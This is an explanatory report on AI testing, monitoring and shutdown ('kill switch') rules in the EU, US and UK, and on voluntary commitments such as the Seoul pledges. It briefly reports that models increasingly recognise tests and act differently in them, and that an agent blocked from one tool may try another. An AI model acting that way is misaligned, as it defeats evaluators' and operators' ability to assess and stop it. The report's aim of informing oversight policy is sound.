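# AI safety testing, monitoring and shutdown rules in the US, EU and UK, and the attempts to coordinate them internationally

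## What testing, monitoring and shutdown rules are, and who can make them

Testing, monitoring and shutdown rules are the laws, orders and agreements under which companies and governments check whether an AI system is dangerous, watch how it behaves in use, and stop it when something goes wrong. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, currently those behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some also cover narrower systems used in sensitive settings, like software that screens job applicants.

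The European Union has put such rules into a single law that binds all its member states. The United States has state laws, presidential orders and many bills, but no act of Congress on the testing or shutdown of frontier models. The United Kingdom tests models by agreement with the companies that make them.

### Testing

Testers mostly use two methods, evaluations and red-teaming. In an evaluation, they give the model a standard set of tasks and score the results; an evaluation for dangerous abilities might measure how much the model helps someone carry out a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people or automated programs act as attackers and look for ways around the model's safeguards, changing tactics as they go. Neither method can prove a model safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, models increasingly recognise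 tests and behave differently in them, and a red team may find nothing because it had too little access. The usefulness of a legal duty to test therefore depends on the quality of the tests available.

Who does the testing also matters. A developer knows its own model best and can test it throughout training, but it then decides whether its own product passes. Developers usually test under a safety framework, a written plan under which the company adds specified safeguards or holds back release if the model has certain dangerous capabilities. In third-party evaluation, a body independent of the developer runs the tests, though it still relies on the developer for access. Governments can test too, and the US and UK each have an institute that does so by agreement with the companies.

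Lawmakers broadly agree that developers should assess the risks of their own AI systems, but disagree about requiring evaluation by outsiders. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes, all of which include a risk assessment by the developer. Legislators in California and New York each included a third-party evaluation requirement in a bill but removed it before the bill became law, while Illinois kept it.

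### Monitoring

Some dangers appear only when people use a system in ways its testers never thought of, so a second set of rules applies after release. The simplest rules require logs, which are automatic records of what a system received and did. Investigators can later use them to reconstruct events. Other rules go further and require the company to monitor the system in use, often with automated tools, and to limit it if it starts to behave differently.

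Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority, within a set time, that a system caused or nearly caused serious harm. The deadline is 72 hours under New York's law and would be 15 days under one bill in Congress. The time limit starts only when the company notices the incident and accepts that it counts as one, so a lot depends on the company's judgement.

### Four things people call a kill switch

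"Kill switch" is the popular name for any means of turning off a dangerous AI. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects that the phrase makes a legal problem look like an engineering one, as if building a reliable button were enough. A law also has to settle who may press the button, on what evidence, and who is responsible for pressing it wrongly or too late. In debates about legislation, "kill switch" covers at least four different measures.

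One kind of shutdown rule requires a company to maintain the technical means of stopping its system, much as safety codes require escalators to have a stop button. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would require large AI companies to be able to halt inference (the running of a trained model to produce answers), cut off users, suspend a suspicious account and shut the whole system down. By itself, this duty leaves the company to decide whether to stop the system.

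A shutdown order gives that decision to the government. Under the same bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use those means after a serious incident, and the company would have to comply even while it appealed. The bill covers both the means and the order because an order is of little use against a company that never built the means to obey it.

Removal from the market comes from product safety law, under which a regulator can make a manufacturer withdraw a faulty toaster. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power covers whether customers can get the model, and Perez points out that it does not let the Commission operate the stop button that the Act requires in certain systems.

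Controlling the computers that run an AI system does not require the developer's help. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a proposal in the UK Parliament, would allow regulations under which a minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system inside it, in an emergency. The data centre's operator would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. The drawback is that shutting down a data centre also cuts off its other customers.

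Which of these a country lacks matters in practice, and there is some evidence on this. Perez had two language models independently classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system. Of those, 632 were classified as cases where a stop was possible in principle but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. But among the 35 cases that involved systems acting largely on their own, technology was what was missing in 30.

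Based on those figures, a power to give orders would fill most of the gaps so far, while a duty to keep a shutdown capability matters more for autonomous systems. I would not rely heavily on the conclusion about orders.

Perez's coding rules counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention. A reader who thinks such content is technically impossible to screen would move many cases to the other category. The second half is based on only 35 incidents.

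### Where the model runs

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests through a chat page or an API (an interface for other software). The developer of such a hosted model can stop it by no longer processing requests.

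An order to cut off access to an AI model can take effect quickly, but it may affect more people than it targets. In June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and no one can recall them. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined users can still find a copy elsewhere. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer has no logs of what they do next. If thieves stole the weights of a hosted model, its developer would lose control in much the same way. The report estimated in February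 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an ability that a government can switch off today may be freely available fairly soon.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, and would not apply to a person running a downloaded copy at home. For open-weight models, the most useful time to act is before release, when testing can still change the decision to publish. After release, a government can act only on the computers that run the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as relatively simple for AI confined to data centres; elsewhere, the authorities must first find the machines. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point likewise noted that AI also runs on phones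 and laptops.

Even a hosted model can be hard to stop once it works as an agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to other software, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control these places. If the developer stops the model, instructions already sent may still take effect. If someone blocks one tool, the agent's program may try another. Cutting the power can destroy the logs. None of these interventions can reverse an email or a payment that the agent has already sent.

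### Compute thresholds

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers. Danger is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The total includes every operation performed during training, regardless of how fast the computers run.

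The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate it. For a large language model of the standard "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, roughly, the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

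Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 operations belongs in its most strictly regulated class, while California's law for frontier models starts at 10^26. The result lies between these thresholds, so the model would fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones. An error within the 30 per cent margin that the European Commission accepts would not change that, because it gives a range of about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25.

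Developers can also calculate the computation used in training from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. At half of peak speed, 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 53 days to train this model.

Training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Under the Commission's method, a developer that trains a small model to imitate a large one need not count the compute used to train the large one, so the small model can gain considerable ability and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, which partly addresses this problem. Other proposals set thresholds in money. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would apply to systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million, at companies earning at least $500 million a year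 from them.

### How each jurisdiction makes law

The EU makes these rules mainly through regulations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the text, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must both agree to it. A regulation then applies directly in all 27 member states, so national parliaments don't need to pass their own versions. The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the law, which are not binding. Companies can choose to sign a code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply.

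In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass a federal statute, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each house votes to override a veto. An executive order is quicker to issue but weaker. The president can use one to direct how federal agencies use the powers they already have, and a later president can revoke it. An executive order cannot create a new licensing system for private companies unless an existing statute authorizes it.

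The fifty states pass their own laws, subject to a governor's veto, and a company that sells nationwide may have to satisfy several at once. Congress can end that through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. This would replace the states' rules with a single set if the federal law included safety duties, but would otherwise remove them without a replacement. The Trump administration has pressed for a light federal framework that preempts state AI laws. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws in 2025 and then dropped it.

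The UK government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and the Institute for Government, a London think tank, calls the passage of its bills virtually guaranteed. Other members can propose amendments, but those that ministers oppose usually fail. An act may also let ministers fill in the detail later through secondary rules called regulations, which are different from the EU instrument of the same name.

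Members who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills, which rarely become law. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* reports that 24 of 296 succeeded in the 2022–23 session and 5 of 202 in 2023–24. The 20 members of the Commons who win a ballot for debating time have the best chance. Others use a Ten Minute Rule Bill, which gives them a short speech at a busy hour and publicity for a cause. Members introduced 32 of those in 2023–24, and none became law.

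## 2021 to 2024: the EU writes testing, logging and a stop button into law for high-risk systems

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and designed it around software built for a specific task, such as scoring exams or screening job applicants. According to europeansources.info, an online guide to EU documents, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and both institutions formally approved it in spring 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties were due to start two years later. Rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added during the negotiations, have their own timetable and supervisor.

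### AI as a product

The EU has long regulated toys, lifts and medical devices in much the same way. The manufacturer shows that the product meets the legal requirements, puts the CE mark on it, and may then sell it in every member state. The AI Act extends this method to software. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, rather than on the "deployer", the organisation that uses it.

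The duties apply to selling a system or putting it into use, so research and testing before that point are exempt, except for testing in real-world conditions. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are also exempt.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, places them second on a scale of four, below banned practices such as social scoring. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, or a safety component of one; the Commission's example is AI for robot-assisted surgery. It can also be high-risk because it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit scoring and policing. A provider may conclude that a listed system poses no significant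 risk, but it must then document its reasoning and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

Neither route depends on training compute or general ability, so a fairly simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a frontier model sold as a general assistant is not.

### Duties before sale

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify and address foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must remove risks through design where it can, and use safeguards, instructions and training for those it can't. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", which the Act does not define.

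The provider must also test the system before sale, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand, so a company cannot pick the pass mark after seeing the results. The company still chooses the pass mark, since Article 9 contains no figures and only requires thresholds appropriate to the system's purpose.

Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks such as tampering with the training data. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must deal with feedback loops, in which the system learns from its own biased outputs.

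Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail for people to spot dangerous situations and follow how the systems operate. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the law in a database of AI laws, lists more exactly what remote biometric identification systems must record: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

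Article 14, on human oversight, contains the stop requirement. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the 2026 changes, has the same wording. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a company selling software that ranks job applications could argue that an option to discard the ranking is enough.

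### Who does the checking

Before selling a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements. In seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III, all except biometrics, the provider carries out the assessment alone, which Article 43 calls "internal control".

Biometric systems may need to be assessed by a notified body, an independent testing organisation approved by a national authority. The provider can choose to assess the system itself, known as internal control, if it has fully applied the official European technical standards. If no such standards exist, or it has applied only some of them, it must use a notified body. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place.

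The manufacturer of a regulated product that contains AI follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows the standards. A manufacturer that adds AI to the product keeps that option only if it also follows standards covering the AI requirements.

So an outside body may examine a face recognition system, but software that decides on loans or university places can go on sale without outside examination. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies exist. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which does not include changes that a self-learning system makes within limits fixed at the first assessment.

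### Duties after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and reviewing information on how the system performs in use. The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

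Article 73 covers serious incidents. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an online copy of the provision, gives the outer limit as 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and must then investigate. It may not alter the system in ways that could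 obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities. Article 73 does not cover near misses, in which someone stops the system before any harm occurs.

Under Article 79, an authority that suspects a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't act, the authority can ban or restrict the system on the national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. Withdrawal stops further supply, while the Act defines recall to include "disabling the use" of a system that customers already have. In effect, a national authority can order a shutdown, but only of a particular system and only after an evaluation.

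### An example: software that protects a power network

Suppose a company develops AI software that monitors power lines for overload and disconnects a line before it overheats. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, so the software is high-risk.

During design, the company lists what could go wrong. The software might miss an overload, disconnect a healthy line, misread a broken sensor or act on false data from an attacker. The company then sets thresholds. For example, the software must miss no more than one in 10,000 simulated overloads and cause no more than one false disconnection a year. These numbers are invented, and others would comply with the Act if they suited the purpose. The company runs the tests and builds the logs.

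The stop function needs particular care because the lines would lose their protection if the software simply switched off. The safe state is therefore probably one in which conventional protective equipment and the control room take over. The company must test this handover too, since the tests before sale must show that the system meets all of the technical requirements, including Article 14.

Software used in electricity supply falls under internal control, so the company assesses its own file, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and sells the software to a grid operator. The operator assigns trained staff with the authority to intervene.

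During a heatwave, faulty sensors make normal lines look overloaded. The software disconnects several of them within seconds, and a city loses power for six hours. Operators press the stop button and restore the supply by hand. It would have been hard for anyone to press the button before the blackout began, so its main benefit is preventing the software from disconnecting the lines again while engineers reconnect them.

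The operator must now immediately inform the company, then the distributor, if there is one, and the authority. How long the company has to report depends on the damage. Engineers restored power after six hours, so the company could argue that the disruption, though serious, was not "irreversible" and that the two-day limit does not apply. The limit is ten days if a patient at home died when a breathing machine failed, and 15 days if the only lasting damage is a burnt-out transformer.

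A paragraph reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 73* limits reporting to breaches of fundamental rights if the provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. If the grid operator had developed the software itself, it might have to report the blackout under those laws instead. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 and asked for examples of how the reporting regimes interact (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

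The authority has seven days after receiving the report to take appropriate measures. It can examine the logs and the company's test results, and may be the first outsider to see those results. If it finds that the company never tested for faulty sensors, it can order a correction or a recall. A recall would apply to every grid operator in that country using the software. The authority would also notify the Commission and the other member states if the problem extended beyond its own territory.

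### What the stop button does not reach

Article 14 gives the stop button to the people the deployer has put in charge of one system. In the example, pressing it stops the software in one control room, while the same software keeps running at the neighbouring grid operator. No official can press it, and Article 14 does not require anyone to do so. A different article requires the deployer to suspend a risky system.

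The button also gives no control over the underlying model. Many companies now build their products on a general-purpose model that runs on its developer's servers. If the grid software used such a model, stopping the software would end its requests to the model, but the model would keep responding to other users. A recall of the software by a national authority would not affect the model either. The Act covers general-purpose models in separate provisions, which the Commission's AI Office enforces.

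Article 14 does not require a stop button for a frontier model sold as a general assistant, because such a model is not a high-risk system. The article mainly addresses malfunctions, foreseeable misuse and people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It does not cover a system that has been copied elsewhere or is working against its operator.

### The 2026 postponement

The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

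Strictly, it postponed only the rules on classification, the technical requirements and the main duties of providers and deployers. The new dates do not cover the articles on conformity assessment, monitoring after sale, incident reports and the authorities' powers, which are in other parts of the Act. This makes little practical difference because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so no system is yet subject to the duties that depend on that status. Article 79 covers any AI system that presents a risk, but for now an authority could find such a system in breach of little more than the bans and the transparency rules.

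The official reason for the delay is mainly that the technical standards were late. A company that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, it has to decide for itself what "acceptable" risk or "appropriate" accuracy means and hope that the authority agrees. Many member states were also late in setting up their authorities and the system for approving notified bodies. The recitals, which give the reasons for the regulation, conclude that keeping to the original date would have raised costs without justification.

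Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the delay only postpones much the same burden on companies until December 2027. The delay can also be criticised from the other side, because people whom these systems assess for jobs or loans must wait another 16 months for protection.

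The argument from missing standards is also stronger for some duties than for others. It is hard to prove "appropriate" accuracy without an agreed way to measure it, but a company can keep logs or build a stop function without a European standard. Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself when the standards bodies miss their deadline, but according to the recitals, those specifications were late too.

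The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that only reduces a grid's running costs might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, but the overload software would still be covered. The regulation moved industrial machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, Parliament and industry had wanted the same treatment for other regulated products, including medical devices and toys.

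The effects of the new dates will outlast the delay itself, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market. If a company sells the first copy of its grid software in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

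## 2023 and 2024: voluntary testing and the first international summits

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the American and British governments dealt with frontier models mostly by asking developers for voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would, among other things, test models before release and let outside experts take part. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

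The government had no way to enforce these promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well the 16 companies kept them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. The association publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies comply, but membership may not explain the gap, because the members also include some of the richest developers.

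### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was an exception to the voluntary approach because part of it was compulsory. Its authority over companies came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are roughly general-purpose models that could also seriously threaten security or public safety. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), a company had to report:

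- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

NIST, the US standards agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself, but this rule did not require them to run such tests.

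The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, unless the Secretary set other conditions. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and capacity. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. The order also called for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models.

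These measures gave the government information but no new power to stop anything. If a company's tests showed that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to report the result but could still release the model.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some of the revoked order's tasks resemble those in a June 2026 order. The reporting duty ended, but CSIS describes the compute threshold as the inspiration for the high thresholds in later state bills.

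### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after Biden signed the order, the UK opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which said that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. They were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

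The signatories committed to identifying shared risks, building a common scientific understanding of them, and developing policies in their own countries, including better tools for safety testing. They also promised to support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They agreed that developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for testing their most powerful systems.

None of this required a government to pass a law. The declaration contains no compute threshold, duty to test, deadline or way to check what a signatory has done. It doesn't mention shutting down a model or military uses of AI. The governments accepted that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which probably made it easier for the US, China and the EU to sign the same text.

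On the second day of the summit, ten countries and the EU met leading developers, and the governments and companies agreed to work together on testing. China took no part in the agreement and is not on the list of participants in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that only the companies developing new models had so far tested their safety, and that this had to change. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that nobody had settled which models would be tested, or when.

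The summit's most lasting product was the International AI Safety Report. It grew out of a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for which governments agreed to nominate experts. The summits continued, but from 2025 their hosts gave more attention to AI investment and adoption.

### The two safety institutes

The UK also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains that companies ran most tests of frontier models themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests related to national security also need secret knowledge that only governments have. AISI would therefore run its own evaluations, looking for abilities that criminals could misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and signs that people might lose control of a system.

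Ministers gave the AI Safety Institute (AISI) no authority over developers. Its founding paper describes it as "not a regulator", and it would neither certify a model as safe nor take responsibility for its release. By early 2024 AISI reported that it had already begun testing models before release. In April 2024 it also tested models already available to the public, and its *Fourth progress report* lists the subjects of those tests as cyber abilities, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous behaviour.

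Following Biden's order, the US government set up its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, gave it access to major new models before and after release. It would also work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and with its British counterpart on suggesting safety improvements. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

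Early access let government testers find problems while the developer still had time to fix them. But they could not force the developer to delay a release or hand over its next model.

Both institutes continued under new names after changes of government. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

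### The Seoul commitments

Companies made the most specific promises of the period at the second summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Three of the 20 signatories are Chinese: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires a company to assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company must also set risk thresholds, the points where a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. Unlike a compute threshold, a risk threshold usually describes something harmful that a model could do.

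The framework must then explain which safeguards will keep the risk below each threshold, and what the company will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Anthropic already had a framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. One of its thresholds concerned models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) recounts that the company prepared for such models by building classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the stricter safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. The policy called for a pause if the company could not put adequate protection in place.

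Under the Seoul text, each company sets its own thresholds, consulting governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has reached them. It may change its approach as the science develops if it publishes its reasons. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers at Seoul decided to develop shared thresholds and to discuss proposals before the French summit, but that summit ended without an agreement on them.

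### Why the Seoul promise is not a shutdown rule

The Seoul commitments include a promise not to deploy a dangerous model, but they neither require companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down nor authorize governments to order a shutdown.

A company might release a model and discover a month later that it can help attackers disable power stations. Under the commitments, the company should then follow the process in its own framework and keep the model deployed only if it judges the remaining risk to be below its threshold. The commitments set no deadline for this decision and don't require the company to have built a way to stop every running copy. No official can overrule the company if it decides that the risk is tolerable.

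The promise could still prevent some harms that a shutdown order could not, because it applies before a developer publishes a model's weights. It also covers development, so a company that kept the promise would stop training a model that was too dangerous even to store on its own servers, where thieves might reach it.

### How well the companies kept their word

The promise to publish a framework was the easiest to check. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early list by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories. IBM and Samsung had published related documents, and the other seven had published nothing. Nvidia later published a framework, bringing the total to 12. The remaining eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not complied when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* appeared in November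 2025, nine months after the deadline.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders could verify, although the signatories had agreed that it should be possible to tell when a model crosses a threshold. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development.

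The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The graders also assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything new.

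Some companies weakened their frameworks instead. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" show outsiders unredacted documents. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk the model adds beyond what competitors already offer.

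In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It published a long explanation, which said that risk was hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone, and that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers might take the lead.

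Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A footnote in that policy had already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Existing safeguards stayed in place after the change, and Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. Their main remaining worry was that other companies would drop their own pledges without offering anything in return.

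By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ overall, the highest of nine grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to treat the grades carefully, but anyone can check the finding on pledges by comparing old and new versions of the companies' frameworks.

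Anthropic may not have broken the Seoul commitments by dropping its pledge. The commitments allow signatories to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic did so.

### Were voluntary rules worth having?

Voluntary rules came quickly. Companies agreed to the Seoul commitments 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, whereas the EU's high-risk rules, which the Commission proposed in 2021, will not apply until December 2027.

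Supporters also argue that developers understood the technology better than legislators did. Their case has some support, because California, New York and the EU later required safety frameworks, which companies had already tried out. But the companies had written the first versions to suit themselves.

Access is a stronger argument for voluntary testing. Government testers examined unreleased models without waiting for a law, and a company may be more open with an institute that cannot punish it. But this works only with willing companies. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, and no one could require them to.

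The companies' record is worst on commitments to restrain themselves. Eight signatories missed even the deadline for publishing a document, and the commitments provided no penalty. The pledge to pause would have been much harder to keep, and Anthropic gave it up, by its own account, before reaching the levels at which it expected the requirements to become unworkable. Its reasoning is hard to dismiss, since a company that stops alone falls behind competitors that carry on. But that is also an argument for rules that bind all of them, and Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for not pressing harder for such rules. Bengio had welcomed the Seoul commitments but said, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

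The voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted Biden's compulsory reporting requirement. Trump ended the requirement by executive order, whereas repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress.

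## 2024 to 2026: California's vetoed shutdown rule and the state laws that replaced it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have turned many of the promises companies made in Seoul into law and required companies to be able to shut a model down. Both houses approved the final text in late August 2024, three months after the Seoul promises, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The dispute mattered well beyond the state because many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters there.

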